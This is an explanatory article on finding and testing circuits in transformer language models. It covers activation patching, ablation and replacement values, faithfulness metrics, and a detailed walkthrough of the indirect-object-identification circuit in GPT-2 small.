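# Isolating Circuits in Neural Networks to Test Interpretability Hypotheses

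## Neural networks as graphs and circuits as subgraphs

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's internal computation that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as completing a date sensibly or ending a sentence with the right name. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by examining the computations inside it. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights with no description of what any of them are for, so nobody can understand a whole network by reading them. But if researchers think a behaviour depends on only a few parts, they can test this by keeping those parts running, overwriting the signals in all the others, and checking whether the behaviour remains. If it disappears, the result counts against their explanation.

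Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### The forward pass of a transformer

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream in two steps.

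In each layer, the attention heads run first. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons produce weights, which the head uses to average a third set of vectors, the "values", from the same positions. It then adds the result to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what it copies. The layer's MLP then applies a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately and adds its own result. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

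Only attention heads move information between positions, which constrains any explanation of a model's behavior. For example, if a model reliably continues the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, some head must have moved information about the 73 to a later position.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

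$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and each $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer $k$. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each component. For a fixed input, this rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant, so the sum is a good approximation, though changing one term slightly changes the scale of the others.

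### From forward pass to graph

A computational graph represents a neural network's calculation as nodes and arrows. Each node is an operation, and an arrow from node $u$ to node $v$ means that $v$ takes the output of $u$ as an input. The arrows never form a loop. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses a common level of detail, with one node per attention head, one per MLP, and nodes for the input embeddings and the output logits. Other researchers use finer graphs, with a separate node for each head at each token position, or for each neuron.

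In a network without a residual stream, a layer typically receives only the output of the layer before it, so arrows join neighbours. In a transformer, the output of a head in layer 1 is still there as a term in the sum when layer 12 reads it. And because it is a term in a sum, a researcher can subtract it and add something else for one reader alone, leaving untouched what every other component receives. This is why the graph has an edge from every component to every later one. (Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them.)

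GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Its graph has 158 nodes, counting the embedding and the logits as one each, and 11,611 edges. If each edge to a head is counted as three, one each for the head's query, key and value inputs, the graph has 32,491 edges.

An edge in this graph marks a possible route for information, but the model may send nothing useful along it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the strength of the connection between two layers using "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. Each attention head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. If the part a later head reads doesn't overlap with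 the part an earlier head writes to, the edge between them carries nothing. Finding a circuit largely means identifying which of the thousands of possible routes matter for a given behaviour.

### Why a subgraph does not run by itself

Formally, a circuit is a subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and a subset of the edges that connect them. The subgraph alone does not determine how to run the circuit. Suppose an MLP normally receives the sum of 40 earlier outputs, and the proposed circuit keeps three of the 40 edges. The MLP still needs an input, so researchers must choose what the other 37 edges contribute.

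Ablation is the general name for replacing an activation in order to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or a value from some other prompt. Copying the value from another run is activation patching. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with the date task. Their second prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1901 to the year 19", which has the same form but no longer rules out the years up to 73. The researcher runs the model on the 1901 prompt and stores every activation. Then comes a run on the 1973 prompt, in which every edge outside the circuit carries its stored value. For a circuit that keeps head A and drops head B, the second run looks like this:

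```
1973 prompt --> head A --> logits     kept: computed afresh
1901 prompt --> head B --> logits     dropped: stored value
```

Head B still contributes a plausible signal, but without any information about the 73. If B normally reads from A, the path from A through B is also blocked, because B's stored value stays fixed whatever A outputs. If the model still favours years after 73, the information must have travelled through A. The reverse experiment fixes A at its stored value and recomputes B, which knocks out the circuit and shows what the rest of the model can do without it.

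A circuit's output depends on the replacement values used for the edges outside it as well as on the edges it contains, so the same subgraph can perform well with one choice of values and badly with another. A circuit's score therefore means little unless the replacement values are reported with it.

### Where the word came from

The term "circuit" comes from research on vision models, where it meant something more fine-grained. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, with edges only between adjacent layers. Their features were single neurons, or directions in the space of a layer's neurons, that represented something recognisable in the image. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curves at a given angle. Strong positive weights, arranged along a curve, connect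 each of these neurons to simpler curve detectors of similar orientation in an earlier layer, while detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues could largely work out the algorithm from the weights. They proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes after an edit to its weights, and later work used tests based on the same idea.

Intervening on activations in language models has a separate source. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics, where a drug may act on a patient directly or through an intermediate step. They treated attention heads and neurons as the intermediate steps. In their worked example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man"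 raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one component, they kept the nurse prompt and gave that component alone the value it takes on the man prompt, which is the same operation as activation patching. In a related test on GPT-2 small, with sentences where "she" becomes "he", overriding the attention weights of 10 selected heads had as much effect as overriding all 144. Many of the remaining heads pushed the other way, so the effect of all 144 was a net total in which some contributions had partly cancelled out.

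*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) added a way to test what a component represents, using a simple algorithm as the hypothesis. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) then combined these ideas in a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and gave "circuit" its current meaning. The paper defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's forward pass that is responsible for some behaviour. The circuit's output is what the model produces after a researcher knocks out every node outside it. The paper also sets out three standards for judging a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

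Wang and colleagues noted that their definition was coarser than the 2020 one. Olah's nodes were features, each with a meaning, while theirs were mostly whole attention heads. Heads are more practical to work with because they are built into the architecture, so a researcher can list all 144 without first discovering anything. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components, and that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Newer work has returned to using features as nodes, and the definition that Barez and colleagues give allows either.

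### Four claims a circuit can make

"These heads are the circuit for this behaviour" can mean four things: that the behaviour is located in these heads, that they are sufficient for it, that they are necessary for it, or that each head plays a stated role in it. These claims require different experiments, and a circuit can pass one and fail another.

A claim about location is the easiest to support. The researcher patches each component in turn and records how much the output changes. A large effect in a few places and little effect elsewhere is evidence that those places matter. The comparison is essential because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere will change the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a single successful patch establishes only that the intervention changes the model's average output. Researchers often then call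 the patched component "the mechanism", which also asserts, without support from the patch, that the model needs the component and that no alternative exists.

Testing sufficiency requires running the circuit alone, with replacement values for all other components. Barez and colleagues score sufficiency as the isolated circuit's average performance divided by the full model's. If the full model scores 4.0 on some measure and the circuit alone scores 3.6, its sufficiency is 0.9. They recommend running the same test on random sets with as many components as the circuit, since 0.9 is unimpressive if a random set reaches 0.85.

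Many papers use "sufficient" for a looser test, in which the researcher copies activations from a run on the original prompt into a run on the altered one and checks whether the right answer returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising. Everything after the patch runs normally and can use the restored signal. For example, restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer would always bring back the right answer but would not show how the model reached it. The guide therefore treats a success as finding a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that the needed information passes through, rather than the whole circuit.

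To test whether the model needs a component, experimenters do the opposite. They leave the rest of the model intact, replace only the component's activation, and see whether the behaviour breaks. In the example above, if the score falls from 4.0 to 1.0 when the whole circuit carries replacement values, the circuit's necessity is 0.75. This test and the previous one can give opposite results. If either of two heads can deliver the answer by itself, restoring one in an altered run brings the answer back, but breaking one in a normal run has no effect because the other still works. If the answer requires both heads, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore make a useful head look useless.

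The first of these cases occurs in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found attention heads that perform a function only after the heads that normally perform it are ablated. Because of this self-repair, a small drop in performance after ablation is weak evidence that a component was not contributing.

Averaging over prompts can also mislead here. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that necessity is a claim about particular inputs, namely that the output on a given prompt would have been different without the component. A mean over a thousand prompts can hide two hundred on which the component made no difference. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but as Vig and colleagues note, an experimenter can run a neural network on the same prompt both with and without a component. Experimenters can therefore avoid the problem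 with averages by reporting results prompt by prompt.

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

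None of this shows what a component does, and claims about a component's role are the hardest of the four to establish. A common shortcut is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity out of a component's activations. But a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, as happens in a network Geiger and colleagues constructed. Their alternative is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that some location inside it holds the sum of the first two. Researchers then run the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, but overwrite that location with its activation from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The output would be 9 if the location held only the first number, and 15 if it held the complete total. Any change in the output would support a claim about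 location, but the claim about role requires the output to be 12 here and to match the prediction for every other pair of inputs. With single digits, there are a million ordered pairs. For language, researchers can test only a sample.

Even a correct prediction can mislead when the patch covers only part of a component's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a counterexample, following Makelov and colleagues. One direction in the activation varies with the input but has no effect downstream. Changing a second direction would affect the output, but that direction hardly varies. A patch along the sum of the two transfers the variation of the first into the second, so the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, but through a route the unmodified model does not use. Patching each direction separately reveals the problem, because neither patch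 alone changes the output.

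## Choosing the prompts, units, replacement values and metric

A claim like "these heads are involved in completing dates" is too vague to refute. A testable hypothesis must specify the prompts, units, replacement values and metric. For the date task, one such hypothesis is: "On prompts like 'The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19', these 12 heads keep at least 90% of the model's preference for later years when all other heads are set to their values from the matching 1901 prompt." A result of 40% would refute this hypothesis.

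The model also has to be able to do the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that GPT-2 small got 92% of name-completion prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions, so there is little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit.

The hypothesis should also specify which wordings it covers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, written in several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped heavily, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A result from one template may therefore be no evidence about another, even when a person would call both the same task.

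### Prompts and their counterfactuals

Many studies use indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right ending is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Patching compares this prompt with a counterfactual, and it can only detect components that behave differently on the two. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several counterfactuals for this sentence, including these:

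| Names in the counterfactual | Right ending | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | John | The answer's identity and its position |
| Mary, John … Mary | John | The answer's identity, but not its position |
| John, Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | None | Every name, and whether one repeats |

In "Mary, John … Mary", the answer is still the second name, so a head that tracks only the answer's position gives the same output on both prompts. Patching it has no effect, even if the head is important.

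The choice of which words to change in a prompt can hide known parts of a circuit. GPT-2 small has three main "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) first changed only the second "John" to "Mary", and patching one head at a time detected just one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. They advise trying several such changes.

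The counterfactual also determines which comparison the model has to make. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

Some earlier studies added random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of writing counterfactuals. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this breaks the mechanism under study. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name is 0.58. With noise on the second "John", their attention was 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers then recovered only 49% of the lost logit difference, compared with 104% when the counterfactual was an ordinary sentence. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers' peak effect was two to five times higher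 with noise than with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible. The replacements should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

Some results are less fragile. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined how protein models detect repeated sequences, using several kinds of counterfactual. It reports that all of them recovered a shared core mechanism, and that circuits found with one kind kept comparable faithfulness when tested with another. The circuits differed mainly in how compact they were.

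For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes, which help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide set of prompts that vary everything the hypothesis covers.

### Units

A researcher can patch whole layers, heads, neurons, or single edges between components. Coarse units are quick to test, but patching one changes many computations at once. Patching one edge tests a narrower claim than patching a head's whole output. Patching a head's query, key and value inputs separately narrows the claim further, because it distinguishes changes in where the head attends from changes in what it copies.

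Researchers also have to choose which token positions to include in the circuit. If the hypothesis is that a head matters only at the second "John", the test should replace that head's output at every other position.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, then refining them, and patching individual paths last. Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each separately. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. Such a peak reflects the effect of the whole window and doesn't show that the middle layer is responsible.

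### Replacement values

Zero is the simplest replacement value, since it requires no other prompts and removes everything a component contributes. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. If a head outputs roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components may depend on that vector, and zeroing the head can break the model even though the head carries no information about the task.

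Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts keeps the part that is constant across those prompts and removes the part that varies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this method for all its circuit evaluations. However, the mean can be a value that the activation never takes. If a component outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its mean is near 0, and the rest of the network may never have received a value near 0 from that component.

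Resampling avoids this by copying the component's value from another real prompt. It is also the basis of causal scrubbing, a stricter test of a full explanation. Papers use "resample ablation" both for copying from a randomly chosen prompt and for copying from a matched counterfactual, and the two can give quite different results. A random prompt may differ from the original in many irrelevant ways. Matching reduces these differences by preserving most of the context, but some behaviours have no natural matched prompt.

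Even real activation values can form combinations that the model wouldn't normally produce. For example, a head might encode "Alice" while the components around it still encode "Mary". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched activations often fall outside the model's natural range, across a wide range of methods. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is another reason to keep differences between prompts small.

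Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, such as a signal for the wrong name. Only deletion measures how much the component's information matters, so they look for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\right]$$

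Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the fixed value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over the damage from many constants. Any extra damage from replacing $A$'s value with zero, its mean or a randomly resampled value must therefore be spoofing.

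On IOI in GPT-2 small, the extra damage was large. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under random resampling, but 88.9% of the loss under matched counterfactuals. Whole circuits also showed a gap. The best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under random resampling.

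The main practical drawback is that a researcher has to fit the constants again for each candidate circuit, because the best values depend on which parts the circuit keeps. This rules out the method for search algorithms that test thousands of candidates in turn. Another reasonable worry is that fitting values to make the ablated model perform as well as possible gives a circuit its most favourable test. Li and Janson would answer that the harsher tests lower a circuit's score because of misleading signals rather than missing parts.

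Mueller and colleagues compared replacement values using one fast search method. They scored the resulting circuits by their distance from the full model across many circuit sizes, where 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, searching with counterfactual values scored 0.03, with means 0.29, and with optimal constants 0.30. This doesn't prove that counterfactual values are better for searching, because the final evaluation also used them, which favours circuits found the same way. In Qwen-2.5, the three scores were close, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

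The right replacement value depends partly on what the circuit should include. A matched counterfactual preserves anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit can omit the components that work this out. A circuit built this way can fail badly when tested with a different kind of replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits that were built with counterfactual values to complete Python documentation. When tested with mean values instead, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation partly because it gives much more complete circuits than activation patching.

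### Metrics

The logit difference compares the right answer $r$ with a chosen wrong one $r'$:

$$\mathrm{LD}=\mathrm{logit}(r)-\mathrm{logit}(r')$$

For IOI, the logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference, which makes the metric useful for studying how the model chooses between names. The metric also suits the residual stream, because components add their outputs to the stream and their contributions to the logits are therefore roughly additive.

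Some tasks have many right answers. For the date prompt, a researcher can add up the probabilities of the right endings $R$ and subtract those of the wrong endings $W$:

$$\mathrm{PD}=\sum_{t\in R}P(t)-\sum_{t\in W}P(t)$$

Probabilities are easy to interpret, but the same change in logits can shift them by very different amounts. Suppose the model is choosing between two words and a head adds 2 to the logit difference in favor of the correct one. If the difference was 0, the correct word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If it was already 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and the head looks unimportant.

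Using probability as the metric can also miss heads that work against the right answer. One example is head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which lowers the right name's score. In one of Zhang and Nanda's counterfactual runs, the name's probability was down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. This head's effect on probability was −0.022, too small for their detection threshold, but they did detect it using the logit difference.

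KL divergence compares the full model's probabilities $P_M$ with the circuit's $P_C$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_t P_M(t)\log\frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

It is 0 when the two agree exactly, and it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. But it also counts changes to words unrelated to the task, and Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it.

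Both guides favour the logit difference. However, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit in a counterfactual run, so a patch that simply damages the model can lower that logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. They also recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. Accuracy can be a good final check, but it is too coarse for exploration because a helpful component may never change the model's answer by itself.

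To turn a metric $m$ into a faithfulness score, many papers compare the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$, using the model with everything ablated, $\varnothing$, as the baseline:

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this metric, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

### The two patching directions

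Suppose two units, A and B, are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. "Noising" puts A's counterfactual value into the original run. Denoising puts A's original value into the counterfactual run. The results depend on how the model combines A and B:

| Output | Original run | A noised | Counterfactual run | A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
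| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With OR, only denoising reveals A, and with AND, only noising does. When the two contributions add, both directions show half the effect.

A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that A is useless. Noising A may have no effect because a backup takes over, and denoising A may have none because another part it needs is still corrupted. Even when denoising A succeeds, it can miss the parts that produced A's signal.

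Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. Noising finds both components, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because the neuron's restored value already includes the effect of the head's output.

Backups in real models are usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed. Ablation can still detect the remaining 30%, but that understates the component's normal role. Noising A and B together would reveal an OR, since the output falls to 0. But testing every pair takes a lot of compute, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and its 11,611 edges form more than 67 million.

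Searching once by noising and once by denoising, then comparing the results, needs less computation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do. They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and for additive edges the second removal added substantially to the damage. OR edges almost always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers of edges. If one returns many more, some additive edges are mislabeled.

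For a whole circuit, noising everything outside it is a stricter test than restoring its components in a counterfactual run, because restored signals can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

### How far these choices move one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much these decisions matter. They kept Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit fixed and varied whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced activations with means or resampled values, and whether they ablated every token position or only those outside the circuit.

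Wang and colleagues had replaced node activations with their means at specific positions and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Other combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes, while using resampled values instead of means, or ablating every position instead of specific ones, lowered the score. Ablating edges at specific positions matches their claim most closely, because they had described their circuit that way. With that set-up, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name was larger than the full model's.

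Smaller details also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean and depended on the order of the names. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.6. Averaging first gives 93%, while dividing first gives 80% and 600%, which average to 340%.

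Scores varied widely across individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Wu and colleagues later gave a milder explanation for the most extreme scores, which tend to occur where the full model's own effect is close to zero. Dividing by such a small number turns a small gap into a huge percentage. In the example above, the 600% prompt has the smaller absolute gap, 0.5 compared with 0.8. Reporting the raw gaps alongside the percentages makes such cases easy to spot.

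The replacement value can change the baseline accuracy that remains when everything is ablated. In a task where the model names an athlete's sport from three options, replacing everything with mean values gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling, which uses values from another prompt, gave 0% because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

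Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit. They tested this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the letters so far are "x". One of the transformer's edges carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three search algorithms that used resampling had appeared to miss part of the true circuit because earlier researchers had defined that circuit by zero ablation. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling.

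| Choice | Sensible default and reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Same length, one detail changed, so that shared context cancels out | Another reasonable counterfactual points to different heads |
| Units | Start coarse, then test the nodes, edges and positions that the claim names | The score jumps when the test switches from nodes to edges |
| Replacement value | Matched counterfactual; mean or optimal constant if no good match exists | The circuit works with one value and fails with another |
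| Metric | Logit difference, because contributions roughly add | The difference grows only because the wrong answer's logit fell |
| Direction | Both, because each can miss parts that the other finds | A unit matters in one direction only |
| Averaging | Average first, then divide, and report gaps for single prompts | A few prompts with tiny full-model effects dominate the score |

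## Tracing the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by hand

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit without an automatic search. They started at the output and identified the attention heads that write to it directly. Then they traced which earlier heads those depend on, working back to the names in the prompt. After finding each group of heads, they ran further experiments to test what those heads do.

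### The task and the baseline

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice, at positions that Wang and colleagues call S1 and S2. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random single-token first names, places and objects.

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged 49%, so the 99.3% figure doesn't mean that the model nearly always writes "Mary".

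GPT-2 small succeeds less often under a stricter test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model write the next word itself and counted only the right name as a success. It succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Most failures came from prompts about giving someone "the keys", where the model failed 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran all 9 million prompts that the original word lists allow when the subject's name comes first, and found that the model also fails for some names, such as Lisa. The circuit therefore explains the model's average behavior over a set of prompts, including some on which it fails the task.

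To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its mean over prompts that contain three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no right answer. A mean over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because a name repeats in all of them. Wang and colleagues also computed a separate mean for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

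### How path patching works

Ordinary activation patching changes what a head sends to every later component. To trace a circuit backwards, a researcher needs to know whether head A matters because of what it sends to head B in particular. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the three-name prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the original prompt and store every activation.
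3. Run the original prompt again, with A's output replaced by its three-name value and every other head frozen at its value from run 2. Record the input that B would now receive.
4. Run the original prompt once more, giving B the recorded input and computing everything else normally. Compare the logit difference with the model's usual one.

Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from A to B that passes through a third head. The remaining routes go through the residual stream, either directly to B or through the MLPs in between. In run 4 the change in B spreads through the rest of the model as usual, so the result measures how much the connection from A to B matters for the final answer. The recorded input can be B's query, key or value alone. If B is the final state of the residual stream, the method measures A's direct effect on the logits. Each reported result is an average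 over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

This procedure treats MLPs as part of the paths between heads, and the circuit contains only heads. The circuit therefore doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute, though the model relies on them. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other MLP by itself has little effect, but knocking out all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

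### From the output back to the names

The finished circuit has 26 heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the right name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
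| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at S2 that the name occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal, using the token after S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are ablated |

Path patching from each head to the logits showed large drops in the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the **name movers**. At the end of the prompt, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, which suggests that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check the weights directly, they took the residual stream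 at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head copies, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but have the opposite effect on the logits. On the same weight test with the sign reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

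Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts a tendency to repeat "love". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect remained. In the IOI task, earlier layers predict the right answer, a name that has already appeared in the prompt, so the head lowers its logit.

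**S-inhibition heads.** The name movers' queries, which the model computes at the end of the prompt, were the most likely explanation for why these heads attend to Mary rather than John. Their values seemed to be plain copies of the name, and their keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to contain much about the task. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four connections together made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the indirect object, as expected if these four heads normally suppress attention to the subject.

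The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where John's name first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that changed one and kept the other, and patched in the four heads' outputs from them. The logit differences were:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
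| Random other name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Subject and indirect object swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. The six results are close to a simple sum:

$$\mathrm{LD}\approx 2.31\,s_{\mathrm{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\mathrm{name}}$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while $s_{\mathrm{name}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7% of the baseline. The experiment is stronger evidence about the heads' role than the drop in attention, because it changed the content of the signal, and inverting both parts reversed the output.

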